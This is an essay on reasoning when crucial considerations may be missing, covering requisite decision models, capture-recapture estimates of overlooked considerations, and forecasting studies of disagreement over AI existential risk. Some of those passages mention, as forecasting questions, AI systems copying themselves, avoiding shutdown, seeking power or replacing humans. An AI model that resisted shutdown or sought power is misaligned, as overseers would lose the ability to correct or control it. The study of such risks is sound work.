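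Bostrom's view that nanotechnology should go slower is a signpost, and it is consistent with the last rung of his ladder, where the verdict is not to oppose nanotechnology funding. Choosing a signpost is easier than deciding what to do, because Bostrom asks only whether we would want more or less of something if we could have it without giving anything up. He leaves aside how much influence we have and what we would sacrifice by using it. The last rung concerns those sacrifices, so it can reverse the recommendation without changing whether we want nanotechnology to go faster or slower.

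One way to test a signpost is to check whether it keeps the same sign through reversals that people already know about. The verdict on funding nanotechnology changes at every rung, but better preparation for its dangers looks good from the second rung onwards. People who had reached any of those rungs could have recommended preparation more confidently than either funding or not funding. A further rung might still make preparation look bad, for instance if being prepared made people feel safe enough to build the technology recklessly.

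### When a model is good enough

An inquiry also needs some way to decide when to stop. Lawrence Phillips, a decision analyst, proposed one in *A theory of requisite decision models* (1984). A model is requisite if its form and content are sufficient to solve a particular problem. The people who have the problem build the model with a specialist, vary its numbers, compare its results with their own intuitions, and use any unease about the difference to improve it. The model is finished when this process stops producing new intuitions.

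In *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* (2025), Phillips describes a case from which the idea grew. Over 11 months, the board of a British manufacturer repeatedly refused to make its best-selling product safer, although the product had nearly killed a user. Phillips interviewed the managers and drew a decision tree that compared the old design with a new one. At the next meeting, several directors disputed the tree's probabilities and financial figures and tried their own. The old design came out ahead only if they made three particular changes together, and no director believed all three. The board approved the new design at that meeting.

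The directors agreed on what to do without agreeing on the figures, which is a real achievement but less than integration. The discursive dilemma could still arise if they pooled their figures. If three directors each accepted a different two of the three changes, a model built from the majority's figures would favour the old design, although each director's own figures favoured the new one. To find out which verdict is right, the directors would have to discuss the evidence for each change, but they have little reason to do so when they already agree on what to do.

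Phillips later added a second test, which is whether the person responsible for the decision has stopped feeling uneasy. He had helped Robb Wilmot, the head of Britain's largest computer company, think about how to spend £200 million on alternatives to mainframe computers. Wilmot tried different assumptions in the model until he suddenly announced that he knew what to do. Phillips never learnt what he decided. That doesn't matter if the aim is to help a manager reach a decision, but Wilmot's relief was not evidence that his plan would work.

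A group with a shared blind spot can pass both tests. Eleven of the 12 Seagate executives whom Keeney interviewed offered no objective concerning society, even when he prompted them. If those 11 had built a model together, they could have run out of new intuitions and felt comfortable with a model that left society out. Phillips's precautions are to include people with varied views, make use of their disagreements and have a neutral specialist run the process. These make a shared blind spot less likely, but people who disagree about everything they discuss may still overlook the same thing.

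Even without a blind spot, a panel can easily go two meetings without noticing a missing consideration. Suppose each of five members has a 2 per cent chance per meeting of thinking of a particular one. The chance that nobody thinks of it in two meetings is 82 per cent. If 20 such considerations were missing, the chance that nobody would think of any of them would be only about 2 per cent. Two meetings with no new considerations are therefore good evidence that the panel hasn't missed many of this kind, but very weak evidence that it hasn't missed one.

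### Estimating how many considerations are missing

Two teams that list considerations separately can better estimate how many they have missed than one team that works until it finds nothing new, because they can compare their lists. Ecologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

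Suppose one team lists 20 considerations, another lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of what the first team found. If it also found half of everything there is to find, its 15 considerations are half the total:

N = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the teams have 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different considerations, so about five are missing. Software engineers have used this method to estimate how many faults remain in a program after several people have inspected it separately. They can check whether the estimate was roughly right as faults appear in use.

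The calculation assumes that a consideration on one team's list is no more likely than any other to be on the second team's, which isn't true if the teams share assumptions. If their common training leads both teams to miss another 30 considerations, their lists won't change and the estimate will still be 30, but the true total will be 60, with 35 missing instead of five.

Even if the teams share no blind spot, the estimate can be almost as wrong when some considerations are harder to find than others. Suppose there are 20 obvious considerations, each of which a team has an 80 per cent chance of finding, and 40 obscure ones, each with a 10 per cent chance. Each team will list about 20, and about 13 will appear on both lists. The estimate is again about 30, which suggests that the teams have missed three or four. They have actually missed about 33, nearly all of them obscure. A consideration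 that would reverse the verdict is likely to be among these, because people would already have taken an obvious one into account.

The estimate can also be too high. If engineers and sociologists each list only considerations from their own field, their lists may share only two entries, and the formula then gives a total of 150. Specialists with separate subquestions therefore can't use this method. An inquiry would need at least two teams to consider the whole question, ideally teams with different training. Somebody must also decide when two differently worded entries are the same consideration. In the first example, if a strict judge finds eight matches and a lenient one finds 12, the estimated number missing is about ten for the strict judge and about two for the lenient one.

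When teams have searched in the same places, it is usually safest to treat the estimate as a minimum. Two teams that each list 20 considerations, with only four in common, would have good reason to continue, since the formula suggests that at least 60 are missing. A large overlap would be a weaker reason to stop. The estimate also doesn't show whether the missing considerations count for or against the policy.

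### What would change people's minds

Members of an inquiry who can't agree may still find out what they disagree about. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023, after experts and superforecasters in its earlier persuasion tournament had failed to change each other's views about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their views.

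For eight weeks, 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI debated online whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the worried participants were all experts in the subject. Participants also held regular video calls with an opponent, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

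The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI. In a final survey, each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group did, so the disagreement doesn't seem to have come from considerations that one group had never heard.

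Participants and organisers also proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known, usually by 2030, and might change people's estimates. For each of the 33 most promising, the participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how they would then rate the risk from AI.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5 per cent, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

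Part of the reason is that a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently think she has more than a 10 per cent chance of later putting it above 1 per cent. If she did, her estimate should already be higher. Another reason is that the worried participants' best cruxes mostly concerned research on making AI systems safe, while the sceptics were more interested in lethal technologies and in real examples of AI systems seeking power. Evidence that settled one group's doubts would often not have changed the other group's views.

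Another measure compares the answer to a crux with being told for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Let *p* be someone's estimate of the risk. Her uncertainty, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person who puts the risk at 25 per cent and thinks a crux has a 20 per cent chance of turning out "yes". Her estimate would fall to 6.2 per cent after a "yes" and rise to 29.7 per cent after a "no". On average, the answer would reduce her uncertainty from 0.81 bits to 0.77, so the crux is about 5 per cent as informative as knowing the outcome for certain. At least half the participants in each group had a crux that scored 5 to 10 per cent or more.

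The project was more successful at showing where the groups agreed. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. When asked about a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30 per cent and the worried group 40 per cent. They differed far more about timing. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. This result suggests that safeguards that would still work in a few centuries are worth having on either view, so a government can use it without deciding which group is right.

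### Looking for better questions

Twenty-two people may have failed to think of the best cruxes. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a more systematic way of finding them. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named an event that was at least 10 per cent likely to happen, often by 2030, and would change this estimate considerably. The interviewee then named later events in the same way, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. The result is a conditional tree, whose branches show how each event would change the final probability.

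The interviews produced 75 questions. A small group of superforecasters rated the most promising of these, along with some of the most popular AI questions on public forecasting sites. Among questions that would be resolved by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. This is a weak test, because the popular questions were not meant to help answer other questions.

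The best question scored 6.3 per cent of the maximum. It asked whether AI systems would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and experts would then judge the world's response ineffective. These scores are averages, and a few strong opinions influenced them heavily. A question about AI systems stopping many people from voting, travelling or using their money came second mainly because of one forecaster, who gave the event a 0.5 per cent chance but would have raised their estimate of the risk of extinction a hundredfold if it happened.

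McCaslin et al. also found that it is hard to predict which questions other people will find informative. To save the experts' time, they had five colleagues who knew the experts' views well choose questions for them. For questions about 2030, the colleagues' rankings tended to be the reverse of the experts' own. One question, about AI systems buying goods by themselves, was picked at random from the bottom half of the list, and the experts ranked it second. In a decomposed inquiry, anyone who shortens a list of questions for other people could make the same mistake.

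McCaslin and colleagues asked how forecasters would respond if several cruxes came true together, which the adversarial collaboration had not done. For four of the best questions, seven superforecasters gave the probability of each of the 16 possible combinations of yes-or-no answers, and the risk of extinction under each. If all four answers were yes, they would on average put the risk at 10.7 times their current estimate.

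Nobody could have worked this out from the separate answers. Considered one at a time, the four events multiplied the estimated risk by about 13, 2, 23 and 2 on average. Together, those factors would multiply it by more than 1,000, putting the probability of extinction above 100 per cent. The comparison is rough, because extreme answers raised some of these averages and two forecasters had changed their estimates by the time of the later survey. But the events clearly overlap as warnings. People have to judge them together to see how much they overlap, and this is practical only for the few questions that matter most.

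These scores measure how much forecasters *expect* to learn. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, once the first questions have answers in 2030, whether forecasters change their estimates as they predicted. If they do, the method will have passed a test that doesn't depend on waiting until 2100.

A shared list of questions may still miss the source of a disagreement. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people often disagree because they see the world differently. The sceptics, for example, expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, and no single event by 2030 would settle whether they were right. The essay also suggests taking another person's breakdown of a problem and filling in one's own probabilities. Carlsmith's reviewers did this with his six premises, and their probabilities showed where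 they disagreed with him.

### Maps of open questions

An inquiry can also produce a list of open questions for later researchers. Open Philanthropy published a list of basic questions whose answers could change which causes it supports. They include how to compare very different causes, how to decide under different kinds of uncertainty (including cluelessness about the long run), how to divide money between several plausible worldviews, how donors should coordinate, and which beings matter morally.

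Such a map is most useful if it shows which answers depend on others. Open Philanthropy notes, for example, that comparing the suffering of humans with that of other species is part of both comparing causes and deciding which beings matter. A researcher working on one of these questions can then find the other. But most entries leave out how an answer would change a decision, and a newcomer would need to know that to judge which question to study first.

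In the meantime, Open Philanthropy wants a way of comparing causes that is "good enough" to guide its giving. The charity evaluator GiveWell made some of these comparisons by asking its staff to judge how a rise in income compares with an extra year of healthy life, and how a healthy year compares with the death of a young child. It took the median answer to each question and combined the two medians to compare income with lives.

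This can give a result that few of the staff would accept. Suppose three people value a certain rise in income at one, two and four healthy years, and a child's life at 30, 80 and 20 healthy years. The medians are two and 30, so a life is worth 15 such rises. But each person's own valuations imply that a life is worth 30, 40 and 5 rises, with a median of 30. Also asking staff to compare income and lives directly would reveal the discrepancy.

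Partial answers can be useful even when they contradict each other. Suppose one team concludes that a nanotechnology project should wait and another that it should start now, because they make different assumptions about when people will begin to prepare. Averaging the two recommendations would make no sense, but anyone who reads both reports can see that the choice depends on when preparation will begin, and can study that next. This works only if each team states its assumptions, because otherwise readers would know that the teams disagree but not why.

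### Acting before the inquiry is finished

Bostrom ended his talk with advice for people who suspect they are missing crucial considerations. He had no "crisp answer" and offered suggestions that seemed plausible to him.

He advises against hasty action, especially when it is irreversible, and favours more analysis. Suppose an irreversible project has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 20 per cent chance of having a hidden flaw that makes it worth −20. Starting now has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4. Waiting a few years reduces the benefit from 10 to 8. If an inquiry is certain to find any flaw by then, waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. If it has no chance of finding one, the project goes ahead regardless and the expected value is 6.4 − 4 = 2.4. Waiting is better only if the inquiry has more than a 40 per cent chance of finding a flaw that exists.

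Waiting may also be irreversible. On the fifth rung of the nanotechnology ladder, people who put off the project lose years of preparation they can't get back. The advice works best when one option clearly keeps more possibilities open, as storing nuclear waste at the surface does, at least while the site is guarded.

Bostrom also recommends changing one's estimates by less than each new argument seems to require, because further arguments will probably follow. Inquirers need to apply this to old arguments too. Suppose they start at zero and always move halfway to the value that the latest argument suggests. If they hear an argument for +40 and then one for −40, they go to +20 and then to −10. In the opposite order they go to −20 and then to +10, so the verdict depends on which argument they heard last. If they instead halve the effect of each argument and add the results, they get zero in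 either order.

To handle uncertainty about morality itself, he suggests imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. Someone who is 60 per cent confident in utilitarianism and 40 per cent confident in a theory that puts promises first would give the first 60 delegates and the second 40. The delegates can bargain, so the utilitarians might agree to keep a promise when doing so sacrifices little welfare, in return for support on a policy that affects millions of people.

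Delegates can bargain only if they know what they want, and utilitarian delegates halfway up a deliberation ladder may not. Bostrom suggests that people in this position give more weight to near-term and convenient aims, even selfish ones, until their reasoning about the far future settles. Like bracketing, this lets people act on what they can assess. But it gives more influence to the aims that are easiest to assess, whether or not they are the most important.

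His last suggestion is to build civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely, focusing more on how people are inclined to use their powers than on the powers themselves. He admits that a new crucial consideration could show this to be wrong, and his example of the Oxford secretary suggests how. If a mailing list can do harm by helping computer scientists work faster, a better method of pooling knowledge could do far more harm, since the people who develop dangerous technologies would use it too.

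The same objection applies to everything on his list. More analysis could uncover dangerous ideas, and caution could leave the field to reckless people. Anyone who accepts DiGiovanni's argument for suspending judgement will say we can't tell whether following the advice makes the far future better or worse.

The advice to keep options open needs weaker assumptions than a recommendation for or against nanotechnology would. One can favour it without knowing whether the missing considerations count for or against the technology, provided that people will probably find some of them, will use what they learn well, and won't lose more by waiting than the knowledge is worth. Any of these assumptions could be false, but researchers can look for evidence about each, for example by studying how often past delays led people to change a decision and what they lost by waiting.
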